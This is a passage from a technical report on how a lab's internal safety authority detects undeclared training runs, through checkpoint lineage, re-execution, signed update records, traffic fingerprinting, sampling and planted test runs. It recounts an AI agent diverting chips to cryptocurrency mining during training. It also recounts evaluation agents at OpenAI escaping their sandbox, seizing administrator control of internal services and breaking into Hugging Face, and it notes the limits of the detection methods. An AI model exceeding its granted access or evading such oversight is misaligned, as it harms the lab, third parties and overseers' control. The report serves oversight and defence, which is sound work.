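Code is the slowest item to check. Baker and colleagues suggest requiring teams to write training code in a standard structure, so that each step has the form

new weights = old weights + u(g₁, …, gᵢ)

where each g is a gradient, the calculated direction in which to change the weights, and u is a short update rule. The reviewer can replace the gradient calculation with a version known to be correct and see whether the result changes. Baker and colleagues would also limit the length of the update rule, for example to 10,000 characters of Python. Most of the remaining scrutiny can then go to the code that runs the model and scores its predictions. They note that a team may have to supply two versions, one for inspection and one for speed, and the authority would have to check that both give similar outputs.

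The proposed tests for data are to trace a sample back to its source, check whether the mix of words or tokens looks normal, and measure how well an existing model predicts the text. Tracing is the most practical in a lab, because the authority can ask the person who assembled the dataset.

### An evaluation that changed the weights

Suppose a job on the example cluster is labelled "weekly benchmark suite". It used 512 chips for 60 hours, or 30,720 chip-hours, and loaded a frontier checkpoint with 200 billion parameters.

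The suite has 100,000 questions, and the answers average 10,000 tokens. Generating a billion tokens with this model takes about 4e20 FLOP, which at 10% utilisation is around 1,100 chip-hours. The job used 27 times that. The program image contains a training library, which is weak evidence because many teams use one image for everything. The configuration is stronger evidence, because it sets a learning rate and schedules a checkpoint every four hours. Storage logs show that the job read 35 billion tokens of text, but the questions total only about 20 million.

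The job wrote a few gigabytes of scores and answers, plus 15 files of about 3 terabytes each, the size of a full training checkpoint for this model. The weights in the last file differ from those the job loaded. Nine days later a declared run started from that file, but the run's register entry lists the original frontier checkpoint as the starting model.

An evaluation may write new weights for innocent reasons. Converting a model to a smaller number format changes every weight slightly, and the reviewer can rule this out by converting the original and comparing the result with the new weights. Some evaluations involve real training. Shavit lists fine-tuning a model on a task as one way of testing what it can do. The owner may have run such a test, and a colleague may later have found the resulting model useful. In that case, the label was accurate when the owner filed it and became misleading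 when the second run loaded that model's weights.

The register needs correcting either way. At 40% utilisation, the training part of the job comes to about 4.2e22 FLOP. If the later run used 7e22 FLOP, each is below the 1e23 threshold for reviewing further training, but together they total 1.12e23. In that case, the later run should have gone to full review, and would have if its entry had listed the right parent.

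### Checkpoint lineage

Checkpoint lineage is the family tree of a lab's saved models. For each checkpoint, it records its parent, the job that produced it, the training data, and the compute used since the parent. A model that combines several others has several parents. Distillation links models through data instead of weights, so the tree also has to record which model generated any synthetic data.

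The tree should identify each file by its hash, a short value calculated from the file's contents that changes if any bit of the file changes. *Protecting the integrity of the training procedure of neural networks* (2020) describes combining the hashes of the data, settings and weights into a single signed value, which a verifier can use to check that a model came from a stated starting model. The scheme relies on repeated training giving exactly the same result, which often doesn't happen on a large cluster.

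Every branch must have a starting point that the authority can verify. Shavit points out that a developer could report one long run as several short ones, each starting where the last ended. To prevent this, Shavit would require random starting weights produced from a known generator and a short seed, so that anyone can reproduce them. Most runs inside a lab legitimately start from an existing model, so the rule there can be that each branch must trace back to a reproducible random start or an identified outside model.

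A gap in the checkpoint tree can reveal unrecorded training. Suppose a training log ends at step 40,000, and the next checkpoint on the branch is marked step 55,000. If each step used 4 million tokens, the log is missing 60 billion tokens of training. For a model with 200 billion parameters, that is 7.2e22 FLOP, or about 50,600 chip-hours. The authority can search for work of about that size in the job records between the end of the log and the date of the checkpoint. If it finds none, the training probably happened on machines outside those records.

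Step counters can be wrong, so it helps to have evidence from the weights themselves. Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud (2023), in *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data*, found that language models briefly memorise the data they have just seen. They measured this for a piece of text d as

memorisation = average loss on held-out text − loss on d

where loss measures how badly the model predicts the text. The score is highest at the checkpoint immediately after the model trains on d, then fades. A checkpoint that really continues from the previous one should still show traces of earlier data.

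The memorisation check was tested on a model with 124 million parameters, trained on 8.8 billion tokens with a checkpoint every 1,000 steps. In a simulated record with a break after the ninth checkpoint, the weights changed by an abnormal amount and the memory of earlier data stopped abruptly. In another test, the weight change and the loss curve were less revealing, but checking only 1% of the data was enough to show that the expected memorisation was missing. The effect was clearer in larger models, up to 1 billion parameters, but seemed weaker near the end of training.

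Lineage covers only the files the lab keeps, so a gap of a few hundred steps may only mean that someone deleted a checkpoint. A run that starts from random weights and produces a model nobody reuses leaves no gap. It might leave a checkpoint with no place in the tree, which the storage team's monthly list of folders with large new files may reveal.

### Which jobs to review

A lab can't review every job in this detail. Dean and Larsen propose drawing about 30 projects at random. The draw would have a 96% chance of selecting mislabelled work if that work takes up 10% of the compute sampled, but only a 26% chance if it takes up 1%.

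If reviewers recognise mislabelled work only 70% of the time, the chances fall to 89% and 19%. Because the draw is in proportion to compute, dividing a run among several projects doesn't reduce the chance of selecting part of it. But the reviewer may see only a small, ordinary-looking piece of a divided run, so the authority should link jobs by checkpoint before the draw.

Repeating the draw each month is more useful for detecting ongoing mislabelling than for detecting a single mislabelled run. If 1% of the compute is mislabelled every month, 30 draws a month have a 97% chance of selecting some of it within a year. If a mislabelled run uses 1% of the compute in March and then stops, the March draws have a 26% chance of selecting it, and draws from later months can't select it.

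The alternative is to choose jobs that look unusual. Useful signs include:

- a label of "inference" or "evaluation" on a job that the telemetry classifier flagged as training
- checkpoint-sized files written by a job that should only produce scores
- a frontier checkpoint as the starting model, with no register number
- a running time several times longer than planned
- outputs that a later training run loaded

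Suppose a lab runs 5,000 experiments and evaluations of equal size in a month, and five are mislabelled. Reviewing 30 at random gives a 3% chance of including at least one of the five. If 200 jobs show the signs, including four of the five mislabelled ones, reviewing 30 of those 200 at random raises the chance to 48%. These numbers are invented, but risk-based selection will do better than random selection whenever the signs are more common in mislabelled jobs than in others.

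Random selection is still necessary because risk-based selection gives no information about jobs that show none of the signs. If the random sample includes a mislabelled job that showed none of them, the authority learns that its list is incomplete. A reasonable starting point is to split the reviews evenly between random and risk-based selection, and to publish that the risk list exists but not what it contains. Shavit notes that a developer has to commit to its records before knowing how a verifier will test them, and that nuclear inspectors also keep some of their methods secret.

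### Human and AI reviewers

AI reviewers are worth using alongside human ones mostly because there are so many jobs to check. If a careful review takes two hours, 5,000 jobs would take 10,000 hours, or more than 60 people working full time for a month. An AI reviewer can read the code, configuration and storage log of every job and pass doubtful jobs to people.

Human reviewers can more easily find out things that nobody wrote down, such as why a team kept a model after its experiment ended, and they can also ask the owner's colleagues. An AI reviewer has only the information the authority gives it, and if that is mainly the owner's description, it will tend to repeat the label it should be checking. It should therefore estimate the expected hours, files and data from the stated purpose, as a human reviewer would, and report each way the job differed. A lab should also be cautious about using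 the same model to launch and review jobs, since it may have the same blind spots in both roles.

Nobody has published error rates for AI reviewers on this task. The authority could estimate how often its own AI wrongly passes a job by having people recheck a random sample of the jobs it passed. If they recheck 300 and find no mistakes, the authority can be 95% confident that fewer than 1% of the passed jobs are wrong, provided the people notice every mistake. Baker and colleagues also suggest keeping programs so that better tools can examine them later, which may deter someone who is confident of deceiving today's tools.

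### Running part of a training job again

Reading records can show that they are consistent with each other. Re-execution tests whether the recorded training really produces the recorded model. Shavit's 2023 proposal relies on a training transcript, which consists of the settings, the data in the order the model saw it, and checkpoints from throughout the run. Inside a lab the procedure could work as follows:

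1. Before training, the team sends the authority hashes of the settings and the ordered data.
2. During training, the software saves regular checkpoints, including the optimiser's running statistics.
3. Afterwards, the authority chooses several pairs of neighbouring checkpoints.
4. The team supplies the settings and data for those segments, and the authority compares them with the hashes.
5. On hardware it trusts, the authority loads the earlier checkpoint and repeats the training up to the later one.
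6. It accepts the segment if the new weights are close enough to the recorded ones.

*Reclaiming the Digital Commons* (2023) explains why the whole sequence matters, not only the final stage. A developer that had promised to use one dataset could train on another first, and checking only the last segments would not reveal this. The authority therefore has to be able to choose segments from anywhere in the run, including the start.

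Choi and colleagues strengthened step 1 by calculating the random seed from the hashes of all the data. The seed fixes both the starting weights and the data order. Changing a single document changes the order, which makes it very hard to invent a second dataset that fits the same checkpoints.

The compute needed to check a run depends on how much of it the authority repeats. If the transcript divides a run of 1e24 FLOP into 200 segments, repeating each one takes 3,500 chip-hours on the example cluster. If 10% of the segments are false, repeating 29 chosen at random gives a 95% chance of including at least one false segment. That takes 101,500 chip-hours, or 14.5% of the original run's compute. If only one segment is false, a check of this size would probably miss it. Storage is less of a burden, since 200 checkpoints the size of Beam's full ones take 1.5 petabytes.

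Choi and colleagues first check every segment with tests that need little compute. When run on 1% of the data, their tests for memorisation and data order use about 1.3% of the original training compute, because they need almost no retraining. The authority can then re-execute only the segments that look odd, plus a few chosen at random.

In experiments by Choi and colleagues, the low-compute tests consistently distinguished segments trained on all the stated data from segments that had skipped as little as 5% of it. These tests could not detect extra data through memorisation, because a verifier has no copy of that data to test. Repeating the segment did detect extra data, including in a case where 5% of the training data was undeclared code. A sudden increase in weight change helped identify which segments were worth repeating, but Choi and colleagues acknowledge that this would miss a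 modest addition to a few segments. Very small changes, such as those that insert a hidden behaviour into a model, would also escape detection.

Their method doesn't cover reinforcement learning, where the model generates its data as it trains, so the data order cannot be fixed in advance. An authority could still repeat the weight updates using the model's stored attempts and, separately, regenerate a sample of those attempts from the weights that supposedly produced them. Nobody has shown how reliable this would be at the scale of a large lab.

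Re-execution also works for jobs that don't train models. Baker and colleagues propose repeating a random sample of a model's answers. If the "weekly benchmark suite" job also hid a training run, this check could confirm every score and still miss the training, because the job did run the benchmark. The authority also has to compare the chip-hours the repeat took with the chip-hours recorded for the job.

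### When two machines give different weights

Two chips can give slightly different results for the same training step. Computers round numbers as they add them, so adding the same numbers in a different order can change the last digits, and small differences grow over thousands of steps. Choi and colleagues measure the mismatch relative to how far the weights moved during the segment:

error = distance between the repeated and recorded weights / average distance that each moved from the earlier checkpoint

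The authority sets the tolerance by repeating honest segments several times on its own machines. It will reject honest runs if the tolerance is too tight and may miss small changes if it is too loose. Using the same chip model and software version as the original run removes some of the variation in results. Baker and colleagues say the rest can be eliminated, possibly with some loss of speed, or modelled statistically.

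This has become easier since 2023, at least for inference. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś et al., 2026) reports that many fast inference systems already give bit-for-bit identical results when the hardware, software and batch size stay the same. In April 2026, DeepSeek released code that gives the same results whatever the batch size, apparently with little loss of speed. To use these advances, the authority has to record the batch composition, software versions and random seeds while the job runs, since nobody can reconstruct them later.

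### Signed records of every update

*Training Witnesses* (Liu and Sharma, 2026) describes the main recent advance in checking training, a system that stores fingerprints of the weights, the optimiser's statistics and the data for each weight update as it happens. A small signing program chains these records together, much like the entries in the authority's append-only copy of the job records. The system also repeats a random 1% of updates during training and checks the results.

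Hashing all the weights at every step would take too long, so Liu and Sharma multiply each weight matrix by a fixed set of vectors and hash the much smaller table of numbers that results. They prove that a change that leaves this table the same must alter many weights at once, which makes it easier to detect by repeating updates. If the 1% of updates that are repeated are chosen independently, someone who falsified 300 updates would have about a 95% chance of being caught.

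The researchers tested the system on models with 100 million to 2 billion parameters. It detected added, removed and substituted data with near certainty, in amounts that earlier research had found sufficient to corrupt a model. When they tried to alter a model without changing its fingerprint, the system still detected every change that meaningfully affected the model's outputs.

Keeping the record made training the 2-billion-parameter model take at most 1.19 times as long and use at most 1.11 times as much memory. If the same overhead applied to a run of 700,000 chip-hours, the record would take up to 133,000 extra chip-hours. That is more than repeating 29 segments would take, but the record would give far better coverage. The overhead for a model hundreds of times larger, spread over thousands of chips, is unknown.

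The practical version also assumes that the trainer cannot forge or modify the signing program, which runs on the trainer's own machines. An internal authority can reduce this risk by receiving each record as the program writes it. In reinforcement learning, the records could show which attempts the model learned from, but not how the model generated them.

### Fingerprinting all traffic in and out

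Cankaya and colleagues propose monitoring the boundary of a data centre instead of individual jobs. A device on every external connection would hash all data entering and leaving, and send only the hashes to the verifier. It would also standardise the parts of each message that could carry hidden information. The operator would keep the full contents.

Later, the verifier picks a hash at random. The operator has to find the prompts, outputs and settings behind it and send them to a separate verification facility. That facility reruns the work, rebuilds the original data stream, and checks that its hash matches. If 0.1% of the records were false, 3,200 random challenges would have a 96% chance of catching at least one false record.

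The amount of data is large but manageable. Cankaya and colleagues estimate that an operator with 100,000 H100-generation chips, all generating text for customers, would store at most 1,260 petabytes a year. The drives would cost about €22.5 million, less than 1% of the cost of such a data centre. They assume very wasteful packaging of the outputs, and more efficient formats could reduce the total by orders of magnitude.

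Nobody has built the device. A software simulation of it handled about 39 megabits per second, while the hypothetical cluster would send out about 320 gigabits per second. Commercial equipment already performs the separate functions at high speed, so the shortfall may be due more to the simulation than to the design. A harder problem is that model outputs are not perfectly reproducible, and the variation could carry hidden information. In the worst case, enough could leak to copy a 1-terabyte model in under three days. Fully reproducible inference would prevent most of this leakage.

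The larger limitation for a safety authority is that the device monitors only what crosses the cluster's boundary. A team could train an undeclared model and use it on the same cluster without anything crossing. The device would be more useful around a smaller area, such as the 16,667 chips that the example cluster reserves for inference, because a model trained there would have to leave before anyone could use it elsewhere. Total traffic wouldn't reveal the transfer, since at full speed the pool could send out a terabyte of ordinary answers in two and a half minutes. The authority would need to look at where the data went and what it contained. Since it is allowed to read the lab's files, it can start with transfer logs and ask about any large file that leaves the pool.

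### What a clean result says about other jobs

Most of these methods are much better at confirming that a visible job matches its label than at ruling out hidden work.

| Method | What it can establish about one job | What it can establish about the absence of others |
|---|---|---|
| Job review | Its purpose, files and chip-hours are consistent | Nothing, except for jobs linked to it through files |
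| Checkpoint lineage | Which model it started from, and the total compute | No large unrecorded stage on that branch |
| Re-execution | The stated data and settings produce the checkpoints in the segments tested | Nothing directly, though it shows how many chip-hours the job needed |
| Signed update records | The same, with some assurance for every update | Nothing about runs that kept no such record |
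| Traffic fingerprinting | The repeated work produced the recorded outputs | Results of hidden work probably did not leave by the monitored connections |

The authority needs a random sample to draw conclusions about jobs it has not opened. Suppose it makes 300 random draws, weighted by compute, from the 28 million chip-hours of experiments, inference, evaluation and safety work, and its reviewers find every label correct. It can then be 95% confident that less than 1% of that compute is mislabelled. That limit is 280,000 chip-hours, enough for a run of 4e23 FLOP. If the reviewers would recognise only 70% of mislabelled work, the limit rises to 400,000 chip-hours, or 5.7e23 FLOP.

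## Following up a discrepancy and testing the system

The authority's checks will find discrepancies, such as chips that were busy without a recorded job or an evaluation that saved new weights. Most have innocent causes, and the authority needs a fixed procedure for finding the ones that don't. In the example month, the coverage test left one gap unexplained: 24 servers had been busy for nine days without a recorded job. They used 41,472 chip-hours, enough for a training run of about 6e22 FLOP.

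### From a discrepancy to a finding

The authority should preserve the evidence before it questions anyone. It should copy the scheduler's logs, chip readings and storage logs for the 24 servers, and ask the storage team to stop deleting files from any folder the servers wrote to. If the servers are still busy, it should also save the list of running processes, which disappears at the next restart. Software deletes many logs on a schedule, and an engineer who hears about the inquiry before the authority has copied the evidence may delete old checkpoints without meaning any harm.

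The authority next checks the innocent explanations, starting with the most likely. It can tell which causes are common from the gaps it traced in its first months. It can check a rarer cause early if doing so takes only minutes or the evidence is about to disappear. The findings in the last column are invented.

| Explanation | Evidence to expect if it is right | Finding for the 24 servers |
|---|---|---|
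| The search omitted earlier runs of a restarted job | More runs appear when the search includes duplicates | None |
| A job record has the wrong end time | The controller's log shows the job still running | No such job |
| Staff were testing new or repaired machines | A ticket with matching dates | No tickets |
| Staff reserved the machines outside the scheduler | An approved change request | A two-day driver test |
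| Someone ran work without recording it | Logins, new files or network traffic | 14 checkpoints on a shared disk |

The driver test explains only part of the discrepancy. The change request is genuine and lists the right servers, but two days on 24 servers is only 9,216 chip-hours, which leaves 32,256 unexplained. The case should stay open until an explanation covers all the dates and hours.

The authority then questions the owner, in this case the engineer who booked the driver test. It should first ask an open question about what the servers did after the test, and mention the checkpoints only later. The engineer replies that a colleague borrowed the servers to fine-tune a model. If an AI agent had started the work, the authority would also need the agent's log.

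The engineer's answer needs support from an independent source, meaning one that the same mistake or lie could not have affected. This could be a supplier's storage logs, a power meter on the rack, or an interview with someone else on the team. Suppose that 2% of gaps like this one turn out to be hidden runs, and that the authority finds a piece of evidence that is five times as likely with a hidden run as without one. The probability of a hidden run then rises to 9%. A second such piece raises it to 34%, but only if the two are independent.

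Finally, the authority classifies the result.

| Result | When it applies | What the authority does |
|---|---|---|
| Error | A record or check was wrong, and there was no undeclared run | Corrects it and looks for the same fault elsewhere |
| Late declaration | A run needed an entry, but nobody tried to hide it | Registers and reviews the run |
| Breach | Someone knowingly kept a run out of the register or falsified its records | Reviews the run, restricts access to the model and informs the lab's leadership |
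| Unresolved | The evidence fits more than one of these | Keeps the evidence and sets a date to return to the case |

In the example, the storage logs confirm the engineer's account and show that the fine-tuning started from a frontier checkpoint. At 40% utilisation, the run used about 4.6e22 FLOP, below the 1e23 threshold for reviewing further training, but the lab's rules require a short entry for any training on such a checkpoint. Nobody had altered a record, so this counts as a late declaration. The classification should not affect how carefully the authority examines the model, because a forgotten run can produce a dangerous model as easily as a hidden one.

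### How unauthorised work has come to light

Staff have found unauthorised work on research clusters in at least three documented cases, but none of that work was a training run.

In February 2014 Harvard University withdrew one person's access to its research computers because that person had used its Odyssey cluster to mine dogecoin, a cryptocurrency. The Harvard Crimson's *Harvard Research Computing Resources Misused for ‘Dogecoin’ Mining Operation* quotes an internal email that said the mining was "consuming significant resources". How staff noticed it and how long it had been running are unknown, so the case shows little more than that such misuse happens.

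The second case comes from *Let It Flow* (2025), a technical report by a team affiliated with Alibaba. It describes how the team's AI agent, ROME, diverted chips to cryptocurrency mining during its own reinforcement learning. Early one morning, Alibaba Cloud's firewall flagged a burst of violations from the training servers, including traffic typical of mining. The team suspected a configuration mistake or an outside intruder, but the violations kept recurring at irregular times across several runs. Team members then compared the firewall's timestamps with their own telemetry and training records, and found that the traffic coincided with episodes in which the agent was running code. No prompt had included an instruction to mine. The report does not say how much time passed between the first mining and its discovery.

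The coverage test would not have detected the mining, because a legitimate job held the chips throughout. Comparing the job's training progress with its chip-hours might have revealed the mining if it had used a large enough share of the chips' compute.

The third case is the July 2026 incident at OpenAI, in which agents taking cybersecurity evaluations broke out of their test environment and later ran commands on the company's own research computers. OpenAI's technical report gives unusually exact times, and the company had several chances to intervene.

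| Date | What staff noticed | What they did |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | A team saw an agent using an improvised message board and reaching the internet without permission | In early July, the leaders responsible for incidents still did not know about the board |
| 27 June | A monitoring tool flagged scanning of the internal network | Responders traced it to an evaluation, and on-call staff advised that it need not stop |
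| 5 July | After a shared software service failed, responders found that agents had administrator control of it | They took it offline, preserved its storage and blocked the known routes; evaluations resumed on 7 July |
| 19 July, 12:03 UTC | The monitoring tool flagged unusual account activity | Responders began stopping the evaluations at 17:37 |

The agents gained administrator control of the service on 26 June. An alert followed within a day, but staff took nine days to recognise the compromise. Between 11 and 13 July, after the evaluations had resumed, agents broke into Hugging Face. On 19 July, they gained control of more of OpenAI's research systems in the five and a half hours between an alert and the first attempts to stop them. OpenAI acknowledges that it could have responded faster to some early signs.

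On 20 July OpenAI's responders found Hugging Face credentials among files they had saved from an outside account that the agents had used for storage. Hugging Face had come across the same account in its own inquiry. These two findings connected the companies' investigations. METR later sent two staff members and a researcher from Redwood Research to OpenAI for six days to examine the agents' behaviour (METR, 2026). They concentrated on events from 7 to 13 July, so the account of 19 July comes from OpenAI alone.

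In both cases involving AI agents, detection tools raised an alarm and people then misjudged it. An authority can reduce this risk by keeping one case file for each machine or service, so that a second alert reopens the investigation of the first. In OpenAI's case, whoever investigated the July failure could then have seen the May observation and the June alert.

The cases give less reason for confidence about detection. Cryptocurrency mining and break-ins send traffic across a network, where security tools can detect it, but someone could fine-tune a model on one rack without contacting anything outside. The record also leaves out cases that nobody discovered, so it can't be used to estimate what share of unauthorised work is found.

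### How quickly to act, and whether to pause the job

After the incident, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) set a goal of raising an alert within 30 minutes of the company's monitoring system detecting concerning activity. For the most serious alerts, safety, security and research teams are expected to pause the activity unless they can confirm within another 30 minutes that the alert is false. OpenAI is also building a way to stop evaluations automatically if nobody responds, according to its technical report.

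That limit suits agents that may be attacking other systems. For an ordinary training job, the authority can calculate how long it has before the job passes a threshold:

hours left = (threshold in chip-hours − chip-hours already used) / number of chips

For a job that has just started, this gives:

| Chips | Time to reach 1e23 FLOP | Time to reach 1e24 FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 2.9 days | 29 days |
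| 10,000 | 7 hours | 2.9 days |
| 50,000 | 1.4 hours | 14 hours |

A two-day inquiry is fast enough for a new job on 1,000 chips but far too slow for one on 50,000. If the job has already finished, the authority might preserve evidence the same day, give the owner two working days to answer, and classify the case within ten. A case still unanswered at the deadline should automatically become "unresolved", so that nobody can leave it open indefinitely.

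The main harm from pausing a training job is usually delay. If the software saves a checkpoint first, the team loses little finished work, and the scheduler can assign the chips to other jobs in the meantime. Pausing work on machines that serve customers is more disruptive and needs stronger evidence.

The authority should not pause a job on a telemetry alarm alone, since the classifier described earlier could wrongly flag about 300 jobs a month. A workable rule for the example lab is to pause any unregistered job once storage logs or code confirm that it is training from a frontier checkpoint. The authority should preserve the logs before the pause and let the job's owner appeal the same day.

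The lab should also decide in advance who can order a pause and who can end one. OpenAI lists both decisions among the responsibilities it is now clarifying. Neither the job's owner nor a manager waiting for its results should approve the restart.

Stopping the job may not be enough if copies of the model remain in use. OpenAI's responders reported on 23 July that every workload using the affected family of models had shut down, then found another checkpoint in use on 29 July. A complete record of each checkpoint's lineage would make such copies easier to find.

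Long pauses are possible even at a leading lab. For two weeks, OpenAI halted reinforcement learning on its latest models intended for release while it strengthened its safeguards. It also stopped many other workloads and decided individually when each could resume. The company says this caused great cost and delay, which is a good reason to settle most cases before they require such a broad pause.

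### When the evidence stays ambiguous

Some cases will stay unresolved because the logs no longer exist or two explanations fit equally well. Baker and colleagues describe five increasingly severe responses to ambiguous findings under an international agreement, and a lab can adapt all five.

The mildest response to a discrepancy is a request for clarification. Arms-control treaties often set up standing commissions of experts for this, and a lab could hold a weekly meeting between the authority and the operator. Many discrepancies should be resolved at this stage, before anyone feels accused.

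The authority next opens a focused investigation, applying its usual checks more intensively to one team or hall. It might review every job there for a month instead of a random sample. Nuclear inspectors do something similar when they recount a plant's material from scratch, which is slow and expensive. Baker and colleagues point out that the time and expense also give the inspected party a reason to keep better records.

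More intrusive checks follow. In a treaty, these might let inspectors read code that is normally confidential. An internal authority can usually read the code already, so it might instead hold formal interviews or get access to the team's messages. It could also bring in outsiders. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* describes on-site work by four organisations, including METR and Apollo Research, with protocols for resolving disputes and speaking to employees.

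Baker and colleagues reserve precautionary pauses for extreme cases. Turning off a suspected cluster would ensure that no violation continued there, but at a high economic cost. A lab can often limit the pause to one job or one model.

Their last option is a partial penalty, or a penalty applied with some probability, meant to deter someone from splitting a large violation into several small ones that each remain ambiguous. Inside a lab, punishing a researcher for an unproven breach would be unfair and discourage others from reporting mistakes. The authority could instead place conditions on the work for three months, such as signed update records or approval before each new run.

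The authority also has to add unresolved cases together. A single gap of 41,472 chip-hours is below the 1e23 FLOP threshold, but a gap that size every month adds up to about 500,000 chip-hours a year, or 7e23 FLOP. The authority can keep a running total of unresolved chip-hours for each team and hall, and start a focused investigation when any total passes 70,000.

### Measuring detection with planted runs

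If an authority has found no undeclared runs, there may be none, or it may be missing them. It can better tell which by having trusted staff plant harmless training runs without telling the people who do the checking. Labs already test other controls this way. OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment* reports that the company used its strongest models to attack the containment around its own training.

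Planting a run tests more than running a known job past a detector, because it also tests the people who handle the alert. A planted run should count as found only if the authority identifies it as undeclared within the time limit. An alert like the one on 27 June, which staff judged not serious enough to stop the evaluation, would not by itself meet that standard.

The test could work as follows:

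1. Two or three people outside the checking team choose the runs and write each one in a sealed register, with its size, dates and starting model.
2. Before a run starts, they send a fingerprint of its entry to someone independent, such as a member of the board. Nobody can then excuse a real undeclared run by calling it a test.
3. The run takes place without an entry in the ordinary register.
4. If the checking team finds it, the organisers open the entry before anyone pauses other work or accuses a colleague.
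5. If the deadline passes first, they record a miss and work out which check should have found it.

The planted work must be safe. It can repeat an old training run on public text or be real research that a separate reviewer has already approved. Using real research also saves chip time. Fifty-nine planted runs of 1e23 FLOP would take 4.1 million chip-hours, about 0.5% of the example cluster's capacity for a year. At 1e24 FLOP they would take ten times as much, which few labs would use for tests alone.

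Suppose the authority finds each planted run with probability d, independently of the others. It will find all n of them with probability d^n. The lowest detection rate consistent with a perfect score, at 95% confidence, is therefore

d = 0.05^(1/n)

If the authority finds all 59 runs, it can be 95% confident that its true detection rate is at least 95%. If the rate were lower, it would find all 59 less than 5% of the time.

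| Planted runs found | True detection rate, with 95% confidence |
|---|---|
| 10 of 10 | At least 74% |
| 29 of 29 | At least 90% |
| 59 of 59 | At least 95% |
| 58 of 59 | At least 92% |
| 299 of 299 | At least 99% |

A single miss noticeably increases the number of tests needed. To show a detection rate of at least 95% with one miss, the authority would have to find 92 of 93.

These figures apply only to runs like those planted. If 50 of the 59 runs imitate forgotten declarations and nine imitate mislabelled jobs, finding all of them shows a detection rate of at least 94% for forgotten declarations but only 72% for mislabelled jobs. The authority should report each type and size separately. It should also spread the runs across halls and months, because 59 runs in one hall during one week may all be found because of the same chance circumstance.

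Planted runs are least informative about someone who has studied the checks and is determined to avoid them. Asking some of the organisers to try to evade detection gives a harder test, but they may not try what a real evader would. The results also go out of date when the lab changes its scheduler, chips or training methods, so the authority should keep planting runs every month instead of relying on one year of good results.
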